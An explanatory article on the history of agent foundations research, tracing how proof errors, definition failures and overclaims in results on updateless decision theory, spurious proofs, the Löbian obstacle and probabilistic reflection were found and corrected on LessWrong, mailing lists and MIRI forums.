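# How errors and overclaims in formal agent foundations results have been caught and corrected

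## What the results are about and the ways they can be wrong

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised agents, motivated by AI safety. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and wants. An idealised agent has an advantage, such as perfect logic or unlimited computing time, that makes it possible to prove theorems about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produced most of the early results. Much of this work first appeared on blogs and forums.

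In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could not justify confidence in a system more capable than its makers, and that somebody first had to work out exactly what problem the system was meant to solve. They compared this to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described the ideal player as a search through the tree of all possible moves. The tree is far too large for a usable program to search, but without that description it would be hard to say why a practical shortcut deserves trust. A theory of agents has to be correct to serve the same purpose, and in most cases nobody can test it by building the agent and watching whether it fails.

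Most of the results concern self-reference, decision theory or logical uncertainty. In self-reference, one question is whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does. In decision theory, one question is what an agent should do in a game against an exact copy of itself. In logical uncertainty, one question is how likely a ball is to leave a machine on the left, given the full blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path.

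### Self-reference: Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The agents in this strand usually reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms consist of a few rules for counting, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. PA's statements are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so a statement of arithmetic can express the claim that PA proves a given sentence S.

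A formal system is consistent if it never contradicts itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system strong enough for a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, though such a proof would be desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that the theorem concerns only proof inside that system. A mathematician may still establish the system's consistency by other means.

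In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability in a formal system is provable in that system. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, as a consequence of a more general result now called Löb's theorem. For PA, the theorem is that if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S. The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out Löb's answer in full.

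*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) applies the theorem to the false statement "1 + 2 = 5". If Peano arithmetic (PA) proved the sentence "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even this modest claim about its own reliability. The same reasoning applies to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it would also prove the conjecture.

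The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within PA, to "if L is provable, then S". If PA proved L, it would prove "if L is provable, then S". It would also prove that L is provable, since PA can verify any proof it has, and the two together give S. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable". Combined with the theorem's assumption, "if S is provable, then S", this gives "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, hence also that L is provable, and hence S.

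Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where S is "0 = 1". If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove that "0 = 1" is not provable, and so, trivially, that "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent wants to build a successor, and both act only on what they can prove in Peano arithmetic. The builder wants to conclude that any action the successor proves safe is safe, but it can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. This defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor, which was to avoid doing all those proofs in advance. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem the Löbian obstacle and list it among their open problems.

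### Decision theory: Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

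Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. An agent who follows CDT is easy to predict, so they typically leave with $1,000.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the predictor's head. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore compares taking only the opaque box, when that box is 99% likely to be full, with taking both boxes, when the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty. It takes only the opaque box.

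On these figures, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, which nobody disputes. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that doing badly in a rigged game does not show an agent to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to the reasoning behind the choice, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the question about playing against one's own copy has the same structure. Under CDT, each copy should defect because neither can affect the other's choice, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

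FDT is related to an older theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, according to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account.

Turning any such theory into an algorithm requires defining what would happen if the agent took an action that it does not take. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is awkward for a deterministic agent, which will only ever take one action. A statement that begins "if it took the other action" then has a false premise, and in ordinary logic such a statement is true whatever comes after the "then". This makes room for a spurious proof, which is a valid proof about an action's consequences whose conclusion is true only because the agent, having found the proof, does not take the action.

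### Logical uncertainty

Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance of facts. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can spread their belief over the possible machines. But the theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball comes out, since the answer follows from the design. Real reasoners lack the time to work out every consequence of what they know. Soares and Fallenstein translate the question into arithmetic, using a sentence of PA that is true exactly when the ball drops into the top chute. The task is to give that sentence a sensible probability before anyone has proved or refuted it.

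Deciding which probability assignments are sensible is the hard part. An assignment that gives probability 1 to a short contradiction is clearly bad, but one that respects every logical implication would require the omniscience that the theory was meant to do without. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or which were possible. Researchers working without those answers will make many conjectures that turn out to be false.

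### Proof errors, definition failures and overclaims

A proof error is a step that does not follow, whether or not the theorem is true. Suppose someone tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing both numbers as 2k + 1 and noting that their sum, 4k + 2, is even. The theorem is true, but the proof uses the same k twice, so it covers only an odd number added to itself. Searching for a counterexample to the theorem won't reveal the error, because there is none, and a reader who already believes the theorem will probably miss it. Catching it requires checking that each line follows from the lines before. The fix is to use a different letter in the second number.

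The slip is harder to see in work on provability. Whenever PA proves a sentence A, it also proves that A is provable. This rule does not imply "if A is true, then A is provable", but the two are easy to confuse because they look almost the same in symbols. For example, nearly everyone believes the sentence "PA is consistent" is true, but if it is, Gödel's theorem shows that PA cannot prove it.

A definition failure is a correct formal statement or algorithm that does not do what its author meant it to do. For example, an author might call an agent cautious if it never takes an action that it has proved harmful, and then correctly prove that a certain design is cautious. But an agent that never looks for proofs is also cautious by this definition, because it has proved nothing harmful, and it could take any action. Checking the original proof line by line won't reveal the fault, but a reader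 can find it by constructing an agent that meets the definition and defeats its purpose. The repair also takes more work, because a new definition needs a new theorem.

Textbook logic provides a real example. Logicians often call any formula a "provability predicate" if it meets three conditions, including the rule about provable sentences just described. In an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, students show that a formula meaning "x is a sentence" meets all three. Gödel's second theorem therefore applies to this formula too, but it implies only that a consistent PA cannot prove that "0 = 1" is not a sentence.

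An overclaim is a claim that a result shows more than it does. For example, a paper might prove that a new kind of agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and so earns more than a CDT agent, while its abstract announces the first decision theory to beat CDT there. Even with a correct proof and suitable definitions, the abstract would be wrong, because evidential decision theory, which picks the act that would be the best news to hear of, has recommended one box since the 1970s. Only a reader who knows that literature would object, and correcting the abstract would leave the theorem unchanged. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable in that system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people commonly take it to show that there are truths nobody can prove. It shows only that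 each system leaves some truths unproved, and another system can always prove a missing one, if need be by adding it as an axiom.

A definition failure can be hard to tell from an overclaim. If the term "cautious" was meant to capture caution, the definition failed, but if it was only a label for a technical property, the fault lies with whoever later read caution into it. Deciding which happened depends largely on what the author said at the time, so it matters where people published and whether the early wording survives.

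### Where the work appeared

The first main venue was LessWrong, a community blog about rationality whose original site ran from February 2009 to March 2018. Users could comment freely, but they needed 2 points of "karma" from other users' votes to post in the discussion area and 20 to post in the main area. The site hid comments voted down to −3 from most readers. Authors edited their posts in place and customarily marked changes with a line beginning "Edit:", as the site's description of itself does.

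A closed mailing list, decision-theory-workshop, ran alongside it and was active by about 2010. Only members could comment, and outsiders saw just what members chose to repost. In *Example decision theory problem*, one member shared a puzzle that Gary Drescher had proposed in April 2010 and asked whether the group should keep working "as a small clique". A reader replied that the clique was barely active and could go a month between emails.

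At first, only the people in the room at MIRI's workshops could object to a result, and results took a long time to reach outsiders, even as drafts. The first workshop, on 11–18 November 2012, brought together four people to work on probability and self-reference (MIRI, 2013). MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists further meetings up to July 2018, and those in the original series mostly had eight to thirteen participants. In December 2013, participants tried writing up seven results during the workshop and in the days after it, in "quick and somewhat dirty form" (Fallenstein, *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, 2013). MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) directed readers who wanted to discuss the results to Fallenstein's LessWrong post.

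The technical reports were numbered but usually had no revision history. For example, Soares and Fallenstein's agenda is report 2014–8 but cites papers dated 2015, and its opening page doesn't indicate whether those papers were forthcoming or the text changed after the report was numbered.

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened to the public on 18 March 2015 after several months of private use, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Many of its early users came from the closed list and from LessWrong. Anyone could read the forum, but posting and commenting were at first by invitation only, according to the original *Welcome!* post. After the opening, outsiders could submit links, which became public once two members had liked them.

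When the forum launched, a reader in the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research* objected to a line in the welcome post that ruled out anything nobody could yet usefully model in mathematics. The post's author rewrote the passage and said so in the thread. The post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, has the new wording but doesn't note the change. The old wording remains in the reader's objection.

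The AI Alignment Forum replaced an older site. It opened as a trial on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) promised to import everything from the older site and redirect its links. Habryka says the older site had run for two years, but it had been public for three and a half. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members could post and comment directly by 2021, and since August of that year others have been able to submit work and get a decision within three days. Everything also appears on LessWrong, where the wider public can comment and authors can keep editing. The FAQ claims that publishing work immediately and having readers rate it serves the field better than journals or conferences do.

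The preprint server arXiv, where Yudkowsky and Soares posted their FDT paper in 2017, has no comment section, but it keeps a dated copy of every version, so anyone can compare the original text with the corrected one. Results often reached conferences and journals last, if at all. Editors there choose a few referees to read a paper before publication, and later corrections normally appear as separate, dated notices. Referees usually share their objections only with the editors and authors, though a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper later put his report online.

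## 2009 to 2014: faults in updateless decision theory found in forum threads

Wei Dai posted the first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT1, on LessWrong in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program, S, that receives an input X (everything it remembers and perceives) and must return an output Y. It also has a list of other programs that represent ways the world might be, some of which run S as a subroutine. For each possible Y, the agent estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

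In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister wrote the theory as a formula. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the world programs would run in way E if the agent returned Y on input X, and let U(E) be how much the agent values E. The agent returns the Y that maximises the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all E. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and did not specify how it works, because nobody knew how to handle logical uncertainty.

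One of Dai's examples shows why the theory is called "updateless". Omega, a reliable predictor, flips a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that follows the theory still counts the tails world after hearing "heads". If the agent starts with $100 and Omega always predicts correctly, a policy of paying leaves it with $5,050 on average and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100, so it pays.

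### Two copies who must choose differently

When Dai worked through examples, he often described UDT1 as finding the best complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, then applying that rule to the input it had received. But under his definition, the agent only looked for the best output for that particular input. He had assumed the two were equivalent because UDT1 takes account of the logical links between different runs of the same program. On 19 February 2010 he posted a counterexample on LessWrong and announced in the title that he was fixing a bug in UDT1.

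Omega has copied the agent and told one copy "1" and the other "2". Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

The copy that hears "1" must work out what choosing A implies about the other copy's choice. If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B. Both options then seem to pay nothing, which is clearly wrong. If choosing A instead implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A. Both options then seem to pay $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well choose A. The copy that hears "2" reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they both get nothing.

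Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. The agent goes through every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, works out what would happen if it followed each one, and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that mapping prescribes for the input it received. Here there are four mappings:

| Choice if told "1" | Choice if told "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
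| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the copies break the tie the same way because they run the same program. If they settle on "A if told 1, B if told 2", each looks up its own number and they win. As McAllister shows, M in the formula now takes a whole mapping instead of an input and an output.

Dai's definition of UDT1 was precise, but it did not describe the rule he had in mind. His earlier examples were unlikely to reveal this error because he had solved them with the rule he meant. He published the correction as a separate post. The 2009 post still has the old rule, with an added note directing readers to a wiki entry for later work.

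The repair makes the calculation much larger. With two options and ten possible inputs, the agent has to compare 1,024 mappings.

### Whether UDT1 had a bug

Some readers answered Dai by solving the puzzle themselves, matching 1 with A and 2 with B because that pairing is natural. Dai replied that the puzzle was easy for a person, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm could solve it just by considering the logical links between its own runs. Another reader rejected the phrase "by symmetry", since hearing "1" is not the same as hearing "2". The objection is fair to the argument as Dai put it, because nothing in UDT1 requires M to treat the two numbers alike.

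One commenter used this freedom to argue that UDT1 could already handle the problem. If M predicts to the copy that hears "1" that the other will choose B whatever happens, and to the copy that hears "2" that the other will choose A whatever happens, then the first copy chooses A, the second chooses B, and they win. One entry in the commenter's table for M was wrong, because it gave a history in which the second copy chose B for the case where that copy chose A. Correcting the entry doesn't change either copy's choice.

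Another reader called this cheating, because the commenter had picked M already knowing the answer. One could just as easily pick an M that made the agent lose. The commenter responded with three conditions that don't mention the right answer:

- M must be certain about what follows from each choice.
- The agent must really get the payoff that M predicts for the choice it makes.
- M must also be right about what would happen if someone forced the agent to give a different output on one input and left the other input alone.

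Going through the cases one by one, the commenter found that every M meeting these conditions wins Dai's game.

The case analysis is correct, but it depends on the game. Together, the conditions make each copy choose the best response to the other's choice, taken as fixed, so the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. In Dai's game, both equilibria without randomisation win. The result changes if each copy gets $100 when both choose A, $200 when both choose B, and nothing when they differ. An M that leads each copy to expect the other to choose A meets all three conditions, but both copies then get only $100. UDT1.1 compares the four mappings and gets them $200 each. A well-chosen M can therefore make UDT1 succeed in any particular game, but the conditions don't guarantee a good one, so Dai was right to change the rule.

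Dai's repair assumes that all the agents have the same source code and preferences. One reader asked what would happen if two differently written agents heard "spades" and "clubs" instead of "1" and "2". The agents might order the suits differently and so break the tie differently. Dai suspected that logical links alone could not always produce a fair outcome between agents with different preferences, because they sometimes failed to do so even for copies of one agent.

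### An agent that searches for proofs

In August 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, published a version of UDT that used proofs in place of mathematical intuition. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the world is a program that runs the agent as a subroutine and returns a payoff. The agent can read the code of both and searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if I do a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

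In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one box. One of those two statements has a false premise, since the agent will only do one of the two things. Slepnev argued that this was harmless. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action pays any sum at all. It would then take the action, so PA would be inconsistent.

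This argument works well against proofs that overrate an action, because the agent takes the action and shows the proof to be wrong. A proof that underrates an action is harder to expose, because the agent avoids the action, so the statement's premise stays false and the statement stays true. The agent is still safe if it searches long enough to find the correct proof as well, because the two proofs together give a contradiction, from which it could prove that the action has very high utility. An agent that stops searching before then lacks this protection.

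The first comment under Slepnev's post raised a version of this problem. Suppose the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to statements, and the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An "evil" module could assign 99% probability to the statements that action 1 pays 1 and that action 2 pays 5. The agent would then take action 2, and both statements would be true. Scoring the module on how often it assigns high probability to false statements would not expose it. The commenter didn't think Slepnev's own proof-searching agent was at risk.

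### How the agent proves that $10 is worse than $5

The danger is easiest to see with an agent that must choose between $5 and $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the derivation line by line. For each option, the agent accepts the first payoff it can prove and looks no further. Suppose that for the $10 option it checks whether it can prove a payoff of $0 before it checks anything else, and that PA can prove this fact about the agent. The reasoning goes as follows:

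1. PA proves "if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is $5" from the world's code, and the agent finds that proof.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. The agent takes only one option, so PA also proves that it does not take the $10.
3. An "if" statement with a false premise is true, so PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is $0".
4. The agent checks $0 first, so it accepts this statement and never gets to the honest one.
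5. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.

This reasoning about the agent can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5. If everything PA proves is true, the agent does take the $5.

This is a spurious proof, and every step in it is correct. The fault is another definition failure, in which the "if" of formal logic stands for what would happen if the agent acted differently.

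The proof also depends on what the agent knows about the order of its own proof search, because steps 1 and 4 go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof". Benson-Tilsen points out that this inference can't always be available. If it were, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein as the first to point out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. Vladimir Nesov and a user called orthonormal then asked for a formal version of the idea.

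In a public thread, one commenter suggested that a hostile programmer could write code that would lead a proof-searching opponent to a spurious proof, but admitted that this was speculative. Nesov could not see how, since a proof about an agent that reads the proof seemed to need to be longer than itself. He later reported that Slepnev had proved, on the closed decision theory mailing list, that the commenter was right.

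cousin_it's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, made public on 25 March 2012, described an agent that checks a proof it receives from outside. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent works out what to do on its own. Action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10.

Slepnev avoided Nesov's difficulty by giving the agent the output of a program, Q, whose code is short even if the proof it outputs is long. Q searches only for a proof of statement X: "if the agent, given Q's output, takes action 1, the payoff is $5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most $5."

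Suppose X is provable. Q finds the proof, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and the payoff is $5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second half, because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds the proof, and the agent takes $5 instead of $10, even though the proof it checked is valid.

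Nesov observed in the comments that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in refusing honest proofs. Slepnev warned that a designer could get the same result by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The honest proof becomes longer because it has to cover that calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay short. A seemingly harmless module that looks first at actions with short proofs might then find the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of $0, the agent might even choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and nobody watching its behaviour would notice anything wrong.

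Users also checked new proofs in the comments. Orthonormal asked whether a world program could trap an agent that searched for proofs itself in order of length. Slepnev didn't know. A user called gRR proposed several such programs, and Slepnev went through the arguments for them. One argument required assuming PA's consistency within PA. Another went, inside PA, from "it is provable that S is provable" to "S is provable", a step that is not valid in PA in general. When Slepnev asked about that step, gRR admitted the mistake.

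gRR then found a version that was easy to prove but noticed that it solved the wrong problem, because no agent of any kind could have got the $10 from it. The final attempt was an 11-line proof. Slepnev questioned its second line, which was supposed to follow from the definitions alone, and gave a case in which the definitions held and the line failed. gRR did not reply. Slepnev apologised for having taken so long to notice the proof, and said it would be nice to be able to subscribe to comment threads.

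### Playing chicken with the universe

The main repair predates Slepnev's example. Nesov worked it out on the mailing list in April 2011, and Slepnev published it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, takes that action immediately. They called this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule breaks the argument for taking the $5. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so the assumption would no longer lead to the conclusion that Löb's theorem needs.

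To apply the rule, the agent must know whether a proof of any length exists. Slepnev therefore gave it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops, and so whether a search for a given proof would succeed. This also removed the 2010 version's arbitrary limit on proof length.

He then showed that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. PA proves the correct payoff for each action from the world's code. Suppose it also proved a wrong payoff, such as $42 for taking one box. The two payoffs can't both be right, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then take one box, and PA would have proved something false.

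Slepnev first wrote that this would make PA inconsistent. A reader, Misha, pointed out that it would only make PA unsound. PA would have proved a falsehood, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent takes one box. The error was small, and the theorem still held under the stronger assumption that PA is sound. Slepnev corrected the word in the post and thanked Misha there. He had just become a research associate of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and had ended the post by saying that he might be more careful in future about "making stupid math mistakes in public".

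Readers suggested other repairs in the same thread. One proposal was to disregard an "if" statement when its shortest proof worked by refuting its premise. Slepnev answered that a perverse choice of formal system could make some proofs longer than others and defeat the test. Another proposal was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action was ever impossible. He objected that this would work only if all copies of the agent made the same random choices, which is unrealistic in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. Members of the closed list had already discussed both ideas, but the readers could not have known that.

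### Search order and what the rule leaves unsolved

In August 2014, Benson-Tilsen asked whether anything simpler than playing chicken would work. His agent also has an oracle. For each action, it checks a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA can prove. He showed that the agent always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves any wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. Every payoff for that action is then provable, so the agent records the first one on the list.

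The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff comes first in each list. If it checks $5 first for the $5 option and $0 first for the $10 option, it takes the $5. If both lists start with an infinite payoff, it chooses correctly. With that order, if PA ever proved that the agent won't take an action, the agent would assign that action an infinite payoff and take it, which is a form of playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen concluded that starting every list with infinity, or with the highest possible payoff, is the only search order that guarantees the best result.

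The word "only" is slightly too strong. Suppose two actions can each pay $0 or $10. The agent checks $10 first for action 1 and $0 first for action 2, and it settles ties in favour of action 2, as Benson-Tilsen's algorithm does. If action 1 pays $10 and action 2 pays $0, the agent can record only those figures, and it takes action 1. Now suppose action 1 pays $0 and action 2 pays $10. If the agent took action 1, it would have recorded that action's true payoff, $0. But it records at least $0 for action 2, which wins ties, so it takes action 2. The agent never chooses badly, even though one of its lists starts with the lowest payoff. The conclusion does hold when payoffs can be arbitrarily large, which Benson-Tilsen's proof relies on.

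*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* makes a more general criticism. The post imagines an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. Someone uses a brain scan to prove that the agent will picture 5. Choosing 10 would mean picturing 10 and not 5, so assuming that the agent chooses 10 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff can be proved. According to the post, the rule does not help, because nobody has proved anything directly about the choice. This is a real problem for an agent that only notices the proofs it happens to come across. But the facts that the agent pictures its choice and will picture 5 together imply that it will not choose 10, and an agent with an oracle would detect that and apply the rule.

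The rule can also make an agent with an oracle choose the wrong action. Suppose one action always wins second prize, and the other wins first prize unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it wins nothing. PA proves no such thing, so the agent should go for first prize. But the rule would make the agent take the first-prize action if PA proved that it would not, and PA can show, using Löb's theorem, that the agent would take it only in that case. The agent therefore concludes that the action wins nothing and settles for second prize.

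Benson-Tilsen had other doubts about the rule. It works by deliberately limiting what the agent can know about itself, and an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. It is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent would have to work out what happens given an action it assigns probability 0, which ordinary probability theory leaves undefined. Telling the agent to take any action it assigns probability 0 might only raise that probability to something infinitely small. He saw this as one reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty.

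## 2012 to 2015: self-trusting agents, a public draft and in-house checking

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who both took part in MIRI's first workshop in 2012, set out the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to agents that each approve a successor much like themselves, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

### The Löbian obstacle step by step

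In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derived the obstacle for an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A cleverer component, which the designers do not fully trust, can suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the suggestion has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

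Anyone who believes what T proves can see that this agent never expects to do worse than its default. Before the agent replaces itself with a successor of the same design, it has to prove the same thing about the successor:

1. The successor will take either its own default action or an action that it has proved, from T, to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, it does exactly as well as the default.
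3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the default, so the action is at least as good.
4. Either way, the successor does at least as well as its default. If that default is no worse than the old agent's, the replacement is safe.

The third step goes from "T proves it" to "it is true". The agent does not yet know which action the successor will choose, so it needs T to prove that this inference holds for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy available. Adding the inference to T as an axiom makes T prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem T becomes inconsistent. If T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the third step is unavailable, and the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

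A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to the 2013 paper, suggested an easier test. The builder would check only that the successor acts on proofs of safety from T and that it builds only successors with the same restriction. The commenter wondered whether it was too serious a drawback that these agents could never improve their logic. A more basic problem is that the test shows only that each action will come with a proof of safety. To conclude that each action will be safe, the builder still needs the third step.

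Fallenstein and Soares also applied the argument to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine's default is to keep running as it is, so it must prove that a rewrite would do better than its own future behaviour. But it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case it could prove anything and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

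### Partial ways round

One way around this problem uses a sequence of theories that starts with ZFC as T0. Each later theory, T1, T2 and so on, is the previous theory plus the axiom that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that reasons with T7 can approve a successor that reasons with T6. After seven rewrites, its descendant reasons with T0 and can approve no successor. Fallenstein and Soares called this solution unsatisfactory.

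In a 2013 technical report, Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted about a limited class of statements. These are statements that something holds at every time, where a computer could check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" qualifies if the world is computable. A comparison of expected utilities also qualifies if the agent discounts the future and the quantities involved are computable. An agent that uses these theories can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. Another of Fallenstein's ideas, model polymorphism, later went into a paper with Ramana Kumar on the HOL proof assistant, according to MIRI's replies to reviewers, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published.

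Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had presented their methods as a partial answer and left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it reasons with probabilities instead of proofs.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent, sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of the liar's sentence, "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, came to the 2012 workshop with a possible way around this. An agent that cannot define truth perfectly might still be able to describe its own probabilities almost perfectly.

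Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences that mention P. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent is then certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, though it may not know their exact values. For example, it must assign a probability of exactly 30% to the sentence "The agent assigns this sentence a probability below 30%." If it assigned 20%, the principle would make it certain that the probability was below 30%, and so certain that the sentence was true, which contradicts the 20%. If it assigned 40%, it would be certain that the sentence was false, which is also a contradiction. At 30%, the agent is certain that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30%.

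To show that one P can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, the authors used a fixed-point theorem. For any coherent assignment P, collect every coherent assignment Q that is certain of all the true statements of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". A solution is a P that belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one if the collections have three properties:

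- No collection is empty. All those statements are true of P, so they cannot contradict one another, and some coherent assignment is certain of them all.
- Any weighted average of two members is also a member, because the average of two certainties is a certainty.
- The collections have no sudden gaps. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches P, and a member of each one's collection can be chosen so that these members approach Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the values that the later assignments give φ. The chosen members are therefore certain of this, and so is Q.

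The argument shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it. The group had spent most of the workshop proving that one version after another could not work, and found this one a day after the workshop was due to end.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* released the result on 22 March 2013 under the names of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The announcement repeated an earlier description of it as "(what seems to be) the first definition of truth" expressive enough for an agent to reason about itself. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about the mathematics, which he called a possible "fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem, but more cautious about its application. Nobody had worked out whether the principle let an agent trust its successors. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved, and that resolving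 it would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent.

### What readers of the draft found

The LessWrong thread grew to 168 comments, and the mathematician John Baez discussed the draft on Google+ and then on a blog.

A reader called tickli found a fault in the draft's main theorem. The draft extends a language L to L′ by adding a symbol for P. As printed, the theorem applied the reflection principle only to sentences of L, which cannot mention P. Tickli suspected that this made the theorem trivial, since an assignment that gave those sentences only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. One of the authors agreed and promised a new version. The proof already covered L′, and the statement was only missing a prime mark, so the printed theorem was weaker than the one proved. Fallenstein, who was not an author of the draft, remarked that everybody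 else seemed to have missed the error.

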